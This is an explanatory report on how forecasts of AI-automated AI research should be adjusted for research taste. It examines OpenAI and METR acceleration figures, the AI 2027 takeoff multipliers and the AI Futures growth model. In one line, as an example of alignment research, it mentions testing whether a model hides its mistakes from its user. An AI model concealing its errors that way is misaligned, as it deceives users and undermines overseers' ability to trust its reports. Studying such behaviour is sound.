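# Adjusting Forecasts of Automated Research Labor for Research Taste

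## Why a count of automated researchers needs a quality adjustment

Research taste is skill at choosing problems and experiments and at drawing the right conclusions from results. Forecasters of AI progress need to estimate it because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI systems. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic give research tasks to agents, which are programs built on language models that can write code, run it and act on the results. Some forecasts start by converting the number of agents and the hours they work into an equivalent number of human researchers. That number is a fair guide to progress only if the agents' experiments are as useful as the ones people would have chosen. If they are less useful, the forecast will be too high. Correcting for the difference gives quality-adjusted labor, which is the amount of work a reference team would have to do to make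 the same progress.

The correction may differ between capabilities research and alignment research. Capabilities research makes AI systems more capable, for instance by finding a cheaper way to train them. Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as intended and to check that they do, for instance by testing whether a model hides its mistakes from its user. OpenAI hopes that one automated researcher will do both kinds of work. But the company also wrote in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), its September report on how its staff use agents, that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace.

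### One turn of the research loop

Suppose a team trains language models and wants to do it more cheaply. One turn of its work might go like this:

1. Choose a question. The team could look at the training data, the design of the network, the training procedure or something else. It settles on the data: web text contains many near-copies of the same document, and perhaps a model would learn as much without them.
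2. Design an experiment. Someone has to decide how large a model to train, how strict to make the filter, what to compare the result with, and what outcome would count against the idea.
3. Write the code that filters the data and trains the models.
4. Run it, which takes chips and time, and fix whatever breaks.
5. Interpret the result. The model trained on filtered data scores slightly higher. That could be a real gain, the luck of a single run, or a quirk of the test.
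6. Choose again: repeat the run, try a larger model, or drop the idea and look at another part of training.

Steps 3 and 4 mostly determine experiment throughput, which is how many experiments a project completes per unit of time, given its labor and compute (the chips and running time it has). The remaining steps draw on taste. This division isn't exact, since a programmer who notices in step 3 that the filter also deletes useful text is using judgment too.

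Taste has two parts, and a researcher can have one without much of the other. Experimental taste is skill at designing and interpreting experiments once the problem is given, so it covers steps 2 and 5, and also step 6 when the team stays with its question. Problem selection is skill at deciding which problems are worth working on. As a recent example, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* mentions that the importance of good reinforcement-learning environments (the practice tasks on which models train by trial and reward) was unclear until they turned out to help models use extra computation when answering. A team that ran excellent experiments on another subject in those years would have shown good experimental taste but missed the importance of these environments.

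OpenAI has sorted its agents' output in a similar way, using a scheme from the research institute Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. Agent output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it, and in mid-2026 the agents' labor went overwhelmingly into the throughput steps. Share of output is a weak measure of influence, since a decision to drop a project may take one sentence, but OpenAI also wrote that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

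### Taste times throughput

The simplest way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Taste enters this formula as a multiplier, the average value of a researcher's chosen experiments relative to those of a reference researcher. Suppose a human team, the reference with a multiplier of 1, runs 10 experiments a month. A team of agents runs 50, but they are worth half as much on average, so the agents' multiplier is 0.5. The agents' research effort is 50 × 0.5 = 25, against the humans' 10, and if progress is proportional to effort, they make 2.5 times as much progress. Counting only experiments would have given a forecast of five times as much. With a multiplier of 0.2, the agents would make the same progress as the humans.

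That last number is why the two kinds of research need separate estimates. If agents ran five times as many experiments in both fields, with a multiplier of 0.5 in capabilities research and 0.2 in alignment research, capabilities research would speed up 2.5 times while alignment research stood still relative to the human team. (These are made-up numbers. Whether such a gap exists is an empirical matter.)

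Forecasters who use a taste multiplier also need to name the researcher it is measured against. Suppose the best researcher at a company chooses experiments three times as valuable as the median researcher's. An AI system with half the taste of the best researcher then has 1.5 times the taste of the median, so two forecasters could give the same system multipliers of 0.5 and 1.5 without disagreeing.

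Forecasters often measure the resulting progress in effective compute, which is training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model) multiplied by software efficiency. If the filter in the example let a model reach the same performance with half the training compute, software efficiency and effective compute would both double without any new chips. If training compute also tripled, effective compute would be six times as large. Effective compute measures progress in capabilities research, so a better test for deception in models may be very valuable without increasing it.

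### Cheap code and scarce compute

Agents have made code much cheaper to produce, and it would be natural to expect research to speed up by the same factor. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has argued that work other than coding limits the gain. If researchers need coding and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work takes a share *s* of their time, then making coding *c* times faster raises their output by a factor of

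1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*c*)

If half the time goes to other work and coding becomes ten times faster, output rises to about 1.8 times its previous level. It could not more than double even if coding took no time at all. Kwa offers the modelling assumptions as a personal opinion, and others at METR disagree. Assuming that coding and other work are used in fixed proportions is an extreme case, because people will use more code in place of something else when it is easier to produce. A comment under Kwa's post says that in product development, the team tests more ideas, more quickly, and finds good ones about as often as before.

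Compute sets a second limit, which remains even if agents take over all the labor. Suppose a lab's staff can prepare 100 experiments a month and its chips can run 150. If agents raise the number it can prepare to 1,000, the lab still runs only 150. Adding more agents then does nothing, but choosing experiments that are a third more valuable on average raises research effort by a third. In practice the limit is softer, because a lab can shrink its experiments to fit more in, though judging which ones will still be informative at a smaller size also takes taste.

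The value of research taste depends on how many ideas a lab can test. Suppose there are twenty candidate ideas and exactly one works. A researcher with perfect taste tests the right one first, while a researcher with no taste picks at random and, with a budget for *k* tests, finds it with probability *k*/20. If the lab can run all twenty tests, both researchers succeed and taste only saves compute. If each test takes a month on the whole cluster and the lab has time for only two, the researcher with no taste succeeds one time in ten. Perfect taste therefore multiplies the chance of success by 1 in the first setting and by 10 in the second, so a forecaster who measures taste on small experiments should expect the multiplier to change at large scale. Agents with mediocre taste can also do very well where experiments need little compute and time, because they can try everything.

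OpenAI's lab in 2026 looks more like the setting where tests are scarce. Its September report lists compute as a limiting factor that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. In August the company restricted experiments on Astra, its new model, to more secure research environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement-learning work on models of that class fell by a further 59.2%, but increased allocation to other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as substitution. One week of data from one kind of workload is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if researchers had other experiments waiting for chips.

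### What OpenAI's task-completion figures measure

The best-known recent figures on agent labor come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without human intervention, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period. Success varied a lot by type of work. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

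These figures mainly measure throughput on tasks that a researcher had already chosen and handed over, so an agent could reach 100% with no skill at problem selection. Experimental taste probably affects the success rate somewhat, since a task of several hours can include design decisions, but the figures don't show how much. On the harder tasks, people often supplied some of that judgment. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

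The doubling from 23% to 46% also does not mean that the agents became twice as good. The mix of tasks changed over those months, so stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both have contributed. Better delegation alone could double the success rate. Suppose, for example, that agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improve. If easy tasks make up 26% of what researchers delegate, the overall rate is 23%. If researchers learn what agents are good for and the easy share rises to 72%, the overall rate is 46%. Given how much models improved in 2026, it would be very surprising if delegation explained the entire increase at OpenAI, but the headline numbers alone are not enough to rule it out.

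Agent runtime can't be converted directly into a number of added assistants. In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Multiplying this by 46% would give each researcher 2.6 additional assistants, but an hour of agent runtime is not equivalent to an hour of human work, and the 46% applies only to tasks of one length. As The Rundown AI points out, runtime measures activity and is little guide to the quality of the output.

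OpenAI's survey of 101 people comes closer to a quality-adjusted figure, because respondents presumably considered how useful the output was as well as how much there was. The median respondent said they would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. If they were indifferent to that trade, 60 people with agents were worth 100 without, or about 1.7 times as much each, though this is still a guess because nobody had to make the trade.

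The November report's only evidence on taste itself comes from interviews. Researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained of "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own edge in ideas would last. A forecaster can infer that the multiplier in capabilities research was above zero in late 2026 and probably rising, but can't determine its value from interviews.

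Another approach is to measure research progress directly instead of counting labor. METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and that the 1.9 estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs.

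An acceleration of about two is well below OpenAI's 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher. The figures come from different companies, so the comparison is loose. Even within one company, dividing the acceleration by the agent-workdays would not measure the agents' taste, because failed tasks and scarce compute also hold progress below the labor count. One would also expect agents to help most with clearly defined tasks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that frontier agents perform poorly on open-ended research questions, but it does not settle whether AI-driven self-improvement depends on that kind of research.

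Someone adjusting a forecast therefore has to estimate how good AI taste is in capabilities research and in alignment research, relative to a named human reference, and then decide how to use those estimates in the forecast. The *AI 2027* forecast relied on expert opinion to estimate taste, while others have tried to measure it. Even with a correct estimate, the forecast can be badly wrong if the adjustment is applied incorrectly. For example, if agents multiply a lab's labor by ten and have a taste multiplier of 0.5, multiplying the two gives a fivefold gain. But if compute holds throughput to 1.5 times its old level and the agents choose every experiment, research effort is 0.75 of what the human team managed alone. The lab would then do better to let the agents write the code and have its people choose the experiments.

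## How AI 2027 estimated the adjustment from expert opinion

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent within a year. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in April 2025 along with several numerical forecasts. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how long it would take to get from AI that has automated all coding at a leading company to AI that far surpasses the best people at every cognitive task. Their median estimate was about a year. They had almost no data on how well AI systems choose experiments, so they asked researchers how much good choices matter among people and extrapolated from their answers to AI.

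The calculation for each stage uses two numbers. One is the time human researchers would need to reach the next milestone with no AI help and no additional chips. The other is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. With a multiplier of 25, one week of work with AI help produces as much progress as 25 weeks of unaided work from the same starting point.

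### The milestones and their multipliers

The first milestone, the superhuman coder, is reached when a company can use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. The agents must also finish coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. They don't have to decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher must meet the same requirements for speed and number of agents in everything the best human researcher does, so its research taste must be at least as good as that person's.

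| Milestone | Ability | Progress multiplier | Human-only time to the next milestone (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Matches the best human coder, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Matches the best human researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Leads the best researcher by twice as much as the best leads the company's median (on a log scale) | 250 | 95 years |
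| Artificial superintelligence | Has a similar lead over the best professionals in every cognitive task | 2,000 | – |

The four years of human work after the superhuman coder would take 0.8 years at a multiplier of 5 and 0.16 years at a multiplier of 25. Kokotajlo and Lifland let the multiplier rise gradually from 5 to 25, and their simulation gives a median of 0.3 years for this stage. If all the multipliers were half as large, every stage would take twice as long.

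AI 2027 based its estimate of a fivefold speedup on a guess that coding would go about 100 times faster, after which waiting for experiments and deciding what to do next would take up most of the time. A company could still gain by concentrating its chips on the most urgent project (1.5 to 3 times faster), running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), losing fewer runs to bugs (1.2 to 2) and testing more in each experiment (1.1 to 1.5). The estimate also included a small penalty, a factor of 0.8 to 1, because copies of one model share blind spots. Multiplying these factors gave 5.8, which was lowered to 5. AI 2027 notes that the true figure could be higher because the estimate left out any help the AI coder might give with choosing experiments.

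### Three estimates of the researcher's multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland made three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher, where research taste is a factor: 417, 26 and 24. They got 417 by extending the list they used for the coder. The midpoints below are geometric means of their ranges.

| Factor | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible prioritization | 1.5–3 | 2.1 |
| Debugging of experiment designs, and early stopping | 1.5–3 | 2.1 |
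| Still smaller experiments | 1.5–3 | 2.1 |
| Still more elaborate experiments | 1.1–1.5 | 1.3 |
| Blind spots from lack of diversity | 0.3–1 | 0.55 |
| Better taste through quantity | 2–8 | 4 |
| Better taste through quality | 1.5–5 | 2.7 |
| Gain already made by the superhuman coder | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying the midpoints gives about 370, and the simulation gave 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. "Quantity" presumably means that many copies can deliberate over each choice. Together, the two taste rows contribute a factor of 11. Without them the total would be about 38, not far from the 25 that Kokotajlo and Lifland finally chose.

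To get 26, they started from an imaginary company and changed it one step at a time:

1. Replace every employee with a digital copy that works 30 times as fast. The chips run no faster, so each copy has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of its own working time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that this cuts the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, and 30 × 0.22 is about 7.
2. Add 30 times as many workers. They can't run more experiments, but they can think harder about each one, watch it as it runs, and do research that needs little compute. This multiplies progress by another 3 (90% interval 1.5 to 6).
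3. Make everyone as competent as the best researcher, for a factor of 2.5 (1.25 to 5).
4. Subtract something for lost diversity, since the workers are now mostly copies of each other. The range is 0.25 to 0.95, with a midpoint of about 0.49.

The product is 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49 ≈ 26.

The 22% in the first step looks like an arithmetic error. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a power law in which each tenfold cut in compute reduces speed to 40% of its previous level. A thirtyfold cut equals log₁₀ 30 ≈ 1.48 tenfold cuts, so it should leave 0.4^1.48, or about 26%, of the speed. Their footnote has the right formula but gives 0.22 as the answer. With 26%, the first step yields 7.75 and the final multiplier is about 29, so the error makes little difference.

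The 40% matters a lot more. It began as a median of 60% in an informal Slack poll of AI safety researchers. The poll had six data points, two of them from one person, who estimated no slowdown for theory and half speed for experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the figure because they thought research at frontier companies needs more compute than the respondents' work did. That seems reasonable, but it halved the result of the first step, from 14 to 7. Someone forecasting alignment research might prefer to keep the 60%, since the respondents were safety researchers.

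The 24 comes from interviews conducted for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). Interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute grew at its usual rate. Their answers ranged from about 1.5 to 20 times the current pace of AI progress, with a geometric mean near 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the mean because about half of AI progress comes from training compute, which would not speed up. They then applied the same factor of 2.5 for competence, which gave 24.

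They dropped the 417 because it "feels too high" and because they trusted the other two estimates more. The interviews give a better reason, which is that people who itemize probably count some gains twice. The interviewees also estimated the gain from single improvements, such as bug-free code and better-designed experiments. Multiplied together, those answers had a geometric mean of 14, nearly three times the 5 they gave when asked directly. A researcher with better taste designs better experiments and stops bad ones earlier, but the table lists taste, experiment design and early stopping in separate rows. The superhuman coder's 5 also comes from an itemized list, however. If itemizing inflated that 5 by the same factor, the 5.8 would shrink to about 2. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the problem with the 417 is a reason to suspect that the coder's 5 is too high.

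The agreement between 26 and 24, which surprised the forecasters, is weaker evidence than it seems. Both estimates depend on the 2.5, so an error in it would affect both. Only the 26 includes a deduction for lost diversity, but the 24 needs one too, because the interviewees had imagined copies of a whole, varied staff rather than versions of the best researcher. That deduction lowers the 24 to about 12. The interviewees' geometric mean would also fall from 5 to about 3.6 without the one person who expected 60 years of progress in three.

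### What eight people said about taste

The 2.5 comes from a survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland ran between November 2024 and March 2025. They asked eight friends, all current or former staff of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. Before seeing the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4. The median answer was 6.25, including a factor of 3.25 from experiment selection. They define experiment selection as coming up with ideas, setting priorities and interpreting results, which is the same as research taste. The best researcher therefore has a taste multiplier of 3.25 relative to the company's median researcher.

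A real company already employs some of its best people, so raising everyone to their level would gain less than a factor of 6.25. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed half the gain on a log scale, which is a factor of 2.5, the square root of 6.25.

The 3.25 is probably the most useful number in the forecast for someone making an adjustment. If AI systems match the superhuman researcher in speed, number and engineering skill, but choose experiments only as well as the median researcher, and people don't choose for them, the multiplier falls from 25 to about 8 (25 divided by 3.25).

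The survey's figure of 3.25 for the median-to-best gap in taste also determines the multipliers above 25. The superintelligent researcher is two such gaps above the best human, and Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that by then engineering will no longer be the bottleneck, so they use the gap in taste alone. Since 3.25² is about 10, they multiply 25 by 10 to get 250. This squares any error in the survey, so an answer of 2 would have given 100 and an answer of 5 would have given 625. For superintelligence they estimate 1.25 further jumps of the same size, or a factor of about 18. They reduce this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, and multiply 250 by 8 to get 2,000.

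All this requires a lot of room above the human range. Kokotajlo and Lifland claim that AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than the top humans at experiment selection alone. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- Skill among people has a long upper tail. The median researcher at a frontier company probably has at least 3 times the taste of the median AI researcher worldwide, and the best researcher at the company has about 3 times as much again. The gains show no sign of flattening near the top.
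- It would be a coincidence if the best person alive were also the best possible. With a vastly larger population, someone might turn up who is about 10 times better than today's best.
- Human brains are only a small part of the space of possible minds. AI systems could differ in size, architecture and learning algorithm, and some of those differences should help.

AI 2027 calls parts of this estimate hand-wavy and highly speculative. A factor of 1,000 is about six successive median-to-best gaps, but the eight respondents described only one. Even if a larger population provides a tenfold gain, the remaining hundredfold depends entirely on minds unlike ours.

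Forethought's interviewees had done research for a living, but they disagreed about whether there is much room to get better at choosing experiments. One said that noise in experimental data limits how good anyone can get at it, and that many people are already very good. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, in which case someone who could pick more of the most valuable ones would gain a great deal. Their estimates of the speedup from better-designed experiments ranged from 10% to fivefold. They were imagining AI copies with ordinary human ability and a lot more time to think, so even the low estimates don't rule out large gains from better judgment.

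### How much taste the first superhuman coder has

The definition of a superhuman coder doesn't require any particular level of research taste, but forecasters still have to assume one because it affects how far the coder is from being a superhuman researcher. Two parts of *AI 2027* conflict on what that level is. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the coder's taste is at the 25th percentile of researchers at the company. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimate in *Timelines Forecast*, published the same month, that the first superhuman coder's taste will be at or above the 50th percentile of frontier researchers.

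The difference in taste itself between the median researcher and one at the 25th percentile is probably small. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that researchers' abilities follow a lognormal distribution, and their figures imply a company of around 1,700 researchers. The best of them would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above the median. If that researcher has 3.25 times the median researcher's taste, someone at the 25th percentile has about 0.8 times the median. The real gap may be even smaller, since companies try not to hire people below a certain level.

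It could matter more for timing. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the automated median researcher up to three human-only years before the superhuman coder, because they think excellent coding makes up for somewhat poor taste. A coder with better taste would arrive later relative to the automated median researcher and need less improvement to become a superhuman researcher. The 5 would not change, because it includes nothing for taste.

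### Criticisms and replies

The samples are very small and not random. Forethought's interviewers found their five researchers through their own professional networks, and think they best represent people who expect AI to progress fairly quickly. In a comment on *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the forecast, one of the forecasters said that a larger, unpublished survey had given similar results, though it was quicker and respondents may have been less clear about the definitions. More respondents would reduce sampling error, but they would still be guessing, because nobody has worked at a company where everyone is as good as the best.

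The critique also objects that the forecast is a long chain of guesses, so one should have much less confidence in the result than in any single step. In the scenario estimate, the multiplier is about 3 if the last three factors are all at the low ends of their ranges, and 200 if they are all at the high ends. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 90% interval of 8 to 139, which is narrower because independent errors partly cancel. But these errors may not be independent, because someone who overrates the value of good judgment will probably overrate both parallel labor and competence. The simulation that produces the dates leaves out this uncertainty by using single values for the multipliers, which the forecasters list as a limitation and blame on lack of time. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgment, and that there isn't enough evidence to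 do without it.

The critique's title refers to Amdahl's law, the rule that whatever doesn't speed up limits the total gain. Kwa's formula for code that is easy to produce is based on the same rule. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of the critique's objection. They argued that if AI chooses experiments that are *N* times as valuable, progress goes *N* times as fast, even if each experiment takes as long as before. The critic replied that AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations and managing training runs, so progress is not simply the product of two factors.

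Much of this dispute was about definitions. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the critic accepted Ryan Greenblatt's point in the comments that a superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, outdo people at any task that would otherwise hold up the work. That makes the multiplier of 25 easier to believe and the milestone harder to reach. The critic still doubted the very large multipliers, with good reason. If an activity that made up a thousandth of the original work did not speed up at all, it would keep the total multiplier below 1,000, so a multiplier of 2,000 would be impossible unless the AI found a way around that activity.

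Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* describes how AI might reach a multiplier of 2,500, the scenario's figure for superintelligence. AI could choose experiments 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and use 1/25 as much compute per experiment. The first two improvements are matters of taste and together give a factor of 50, which is 15 times the gap between the median and best researchers that the eight respondents reported.

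In his comments on the original critique, Greenblatt also thought the multipliers were too high, but he thought the human-only times were somewhat too long. Because the forecast divides one by the other, the errors would partly cancel, so he expected only a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. Lifland has since called the human-only times the weakest part of the method. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast episode released in August 2026 but recorded earlier, he said the multipliers came from surveys and the team's own rough calculations, while the human-only times were rougher still, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. He also said that a very fast takeoff would probably come mostly from research taste, and that how quickly AI taste improves as models become more capable "essentially hasn't been studied at all, publicly at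 least".

In the same interview he described a mistake in how the timelines forecast had applied the multipliers. If AI makes a lab twice as productive, the lab makes progress twice as fast as people would from the same starting point. The timelines model instead doubled the earlier pace, without accounting for improvements getting harder to find. Lifland said an AI that multiplied productivity a million times would still make little progress if algorithms were already close to their limit. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because its human-only times start from the same milestone as its multipliers.

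The timelines code also had a bug in how it raised the multiplier between milestones. In Lifland and Jurkovic's example, a multiplier halfway between 1.1 and 8.5 came out as 3.06 instead of 1.87. The bug moved the model's median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the blogger titotal found other problems with the timelines forecast but did not address the takeoff multipliers. The group published a successor model in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), better modeling, mainly of how AI speeds up AI research, shifted the group's median for full coding automation by roughly three to five years.

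## Building research taste into a growth model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its list of milestones and multipliers with a system of equations, the AI Futures Model. *AI 2027* had estimated a progress multiplier of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher directly from survey answers. In the new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, a forecaster enters how good AI research taste is at some level of capability and how quickly it improves, and the equations give the resulting speed of research. Someone who disagrees about taste can change those two numbers without changing the rest of the model.

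### From coding labor to software efficiency

The equations form a loop. Coding labor and experimental compute determine experiment throughput, *X*. Multiplying throughput by taste, *T*, gives research effort, which raises software efficiency, *S*. Multiplying software efficiency by training compute gives effective compute, *E*, which determines how much of the coding AI can do and how good its taste is.

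The modelers treat coding as a collection of tasks that only partly substitute for each other. As effective compute rises, AI can do more of the tasks, and human coders move to the remaining ones. If AI does half the tasks at negligible cost, total coding labor rises by a factor of 2.8 at the default setting, compared with 2 under Kwa's assumption of fixed proportions.

Throughput combines this labor with compute:

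X = [α·C^(0.65ρ) + (1 − α)·L^(0.5ρ)]^(1/ρ)

*C* is compute for experiments and *L* is coding labor, each relative to its starting level, and *α* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 represent diminishing returns, so a hundred times as many coders help only as much as coders who are ten times as fast. The parameter *ρ* has a median estimate of −0.155. Because *ρ* is negative, a shortage of either input limits throughput no matter how much there is of the other.

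With *α* = 0.7 (an illustrative value), the formula implies that a hundredfold increase in coding labor raises throughput by a factor of 1.8, and a ten-thousandfold increase raises it by a factor of 2.9. Ten times as much compute, with no extra labor, raises it by a factor of 2.7. Unlimited labor raises it by a factor of 10, but the modelers are very unsure where this ceiling is. Their 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labor runs from 2 to 201 times the starting speed.

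Research effort then improves software according to a growth equation from the economist Charles Jones:

dS/dt = S^(1−β)·T·X

Dividing both sides by *S* gives the growth rate of software efficiency, T·X / S^β, where *β* describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. Lifland's median value for *β* is 0.315, so each time software efficiency doubles, a lab needs about 1.24 (2^0.315) times as much research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. If a lab doubles its taste once and changes nothing else, its software at first improves twice as fast. By the time efficiency has quadrupled, growth has slowed to 1.3 times the original rate.

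### The taste scale

The model measures the research taste of people and AI on the same scale. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7. Taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor, 3.7^(1/3.1) or about 1.5, and about 1.6 standard deviations double it. This 3.7-fold range is slightly wider than the factor of 3.25 from the *AI 2027* survey.

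On this scale, AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations for each doubling of effective compute. Each standard deviation multiplies taste by a constant factor, so taste is proportional to *E*^*m*, where *m* is the number of times taste doubles per doubling of effective compute. Lifland's median parameters imply *m* = 0.248. A doubling of effective compute then improves taste by 19%, and AI needs roughly 200 times as much effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's.

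The modelers had no historical data on AI taste to estimate this slope from, so they looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other metrics and assumed taste would be similar. Suppose, for example, that AI matched the median person at some skill and then needed a hundredfold increase in effective compute to match the best person in a thousand. The slope would be 3.1 standard deviations over two tenfold increases, or 1.55 per tenfold increase. Lifland's median slope works out to about 1.35. One reason to doubt the analogy is that skills with a long record of scores tend to be easy to score, so AI companies can train directly on them, whereas it is much harder to score whether an experiment was worth running.

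The starting level, the research taste of the first automated coder, is also a guess. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a project's whole coding staff, which is a weaker requirement than the one for the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo did a spot check with his own settings, under which AI has the same effect in May 2030 as making every coder ten times as fast. AI taste at that point equals that of the median researcher at an AI company, which he thought sounded about right.

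The model calculates a lab's research taste by replacing every researcher whose taste is worse than the AI's with the AI, then averaging over everyone. The figures below follow from the lognormal scale. With no AI, the average is 1.09, slightly above the median because the best researchers raise it.

| AI taste, in standard deviations from the median researcher | AI taste | Lab's average taste | Gain over the lab with no AI |
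|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.65 | 1.11 | 2% |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.23 | 12% |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.59 | 46% |
| +2 | 2.3 | 2.34 | 2.1 times |
| +3.1 | 3.7 | 3.70 | 3.4 times |

AI taste makes almost no difference to the lab until it passes the median, after which the lab's taste roughly equals the AI's. AI judgment could therefore be improving quickly even if a forecaster sees little effect from it today. For example, when an AI's taste improves by a factor of 2.3, from one standard deviation below the median to one above, the lab's average rises by only 43%.

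### The taste-only singularity

Suppose AI does all the research, and from then on neither coding nor compute adds anything more. Better software improves research taste, which in turn improves the software. Does progress speed up or slow down?

With training compute fixed, effective compute is proportional to *S*, so taste is proportional to *S*^*m*. Putting this into the growth rate T·X / S^β, with *X* constant, gives

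growth rate ∝ S^(m − β)

If *m* is larger than *β*, growth accelerates as software improves. The modelers call this a taste-only singularity because, without an upper limit on taste, software efficiency would become infinite in finite time. If *m* is smaller than *β*, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than AI's ability to find them, and growth slows.

At Lifland's median values, growth slows slightly. Each doubling of software efficiency makes further improvement 24% harder and taste 19% better, so the next doubling takes about 5% longer. The modelers report 20% because they count doublings of the AI's contribution to research instead of doublings of software efficiency. For taste to double, software has to become about 16 times as efficient, which raises the difficulty by a factor of 2.4. With twice the taste and 2.4 times the difficulty, the next doubling of taste takes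 1.2 times as long. In general, this ratio is 2^(β/m − 1).

The median case would cross the threshold if its slope were 27% steeper. The modelers estimated the slope only roughly, so it is not surprising that the simulations split, with 38% having a taste-only singularity under Lifland's December 2025 parameters. In *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 66% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about three times the length of the first. Only 17% of the new simulations are roughly that aggressive or more so. The modelers attribute most of the difference to how quickly AI taste improves, because they estimated the human range explicitly in both forecasts and their new value for *β*, if anything, favors fast growth.

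A lab can progress very quickly without a taste-only singularity, because in practice its compute keeps growing. Suppose throughput is fixed but training compute doubles every year. The extra training compute also improves taste, and the growth rate of software approaches *m*/(*β* − *m*) times the growth rate of training compute. At the median values, that is 3.7 doublings a year, or a factor of 13, at least until taste reaches its limits. If taste didn't improve, the growth rate of software would decline toward zero. The closer *m* is to *β*, the faster software grows for a given rate of compute growth, so the forecast doesn't change sharply at the threshold.

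In the simulations, the chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence is 26% within a year and 43% within three years. Lifland's own estimates are higher, at 30% and 60%, partly because a lab with a huge supply of AI labor could move into research that needs less compute, which the equations don't allow for.

### Kwa's objections

Thomas Kwa talked to two of the modelers for about an hour, then summarized the model in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and listed his doubts about it, several of which concern research taste.

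Kwa doubts that a lab's taste is the average of its researchers' taste. Under the averaging rule, the top 0.3% of researchers contribute only about 1% of the total, even though their taste is 3.7 times the median. Real labs let some of these people set the direction for everyone else. The modelers agreed that a different kind of average would be better, and said they had planned to switch but ran out of time. They thought doing it properly would be complicated because they would have to model how much experimental compute each person or AI controls. They also leave out any benefit from combining human and AI taste, such as a person vetoing an AI's worst ideas.

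This objection matters most for the years before AI matches the best researcher. If good leadership already gives a lab an effective taste of 2 instead of 1.09, an AI with median taste would contribute nothing through its judgment, instead of the 12% in the table. An AI as good as the best researcher would improve the lab's taste by a factor of 1.85 instead of 3.4. Counting half the gain on a log scale, as *AI 2027* did, would give about 1.9, so restoring that allowance would probably fix most of the problem. The condition for a taste-only singularity stays the same, because once AI is better than everyone at the lab, the researchers' taste no longer needs to be averaged.

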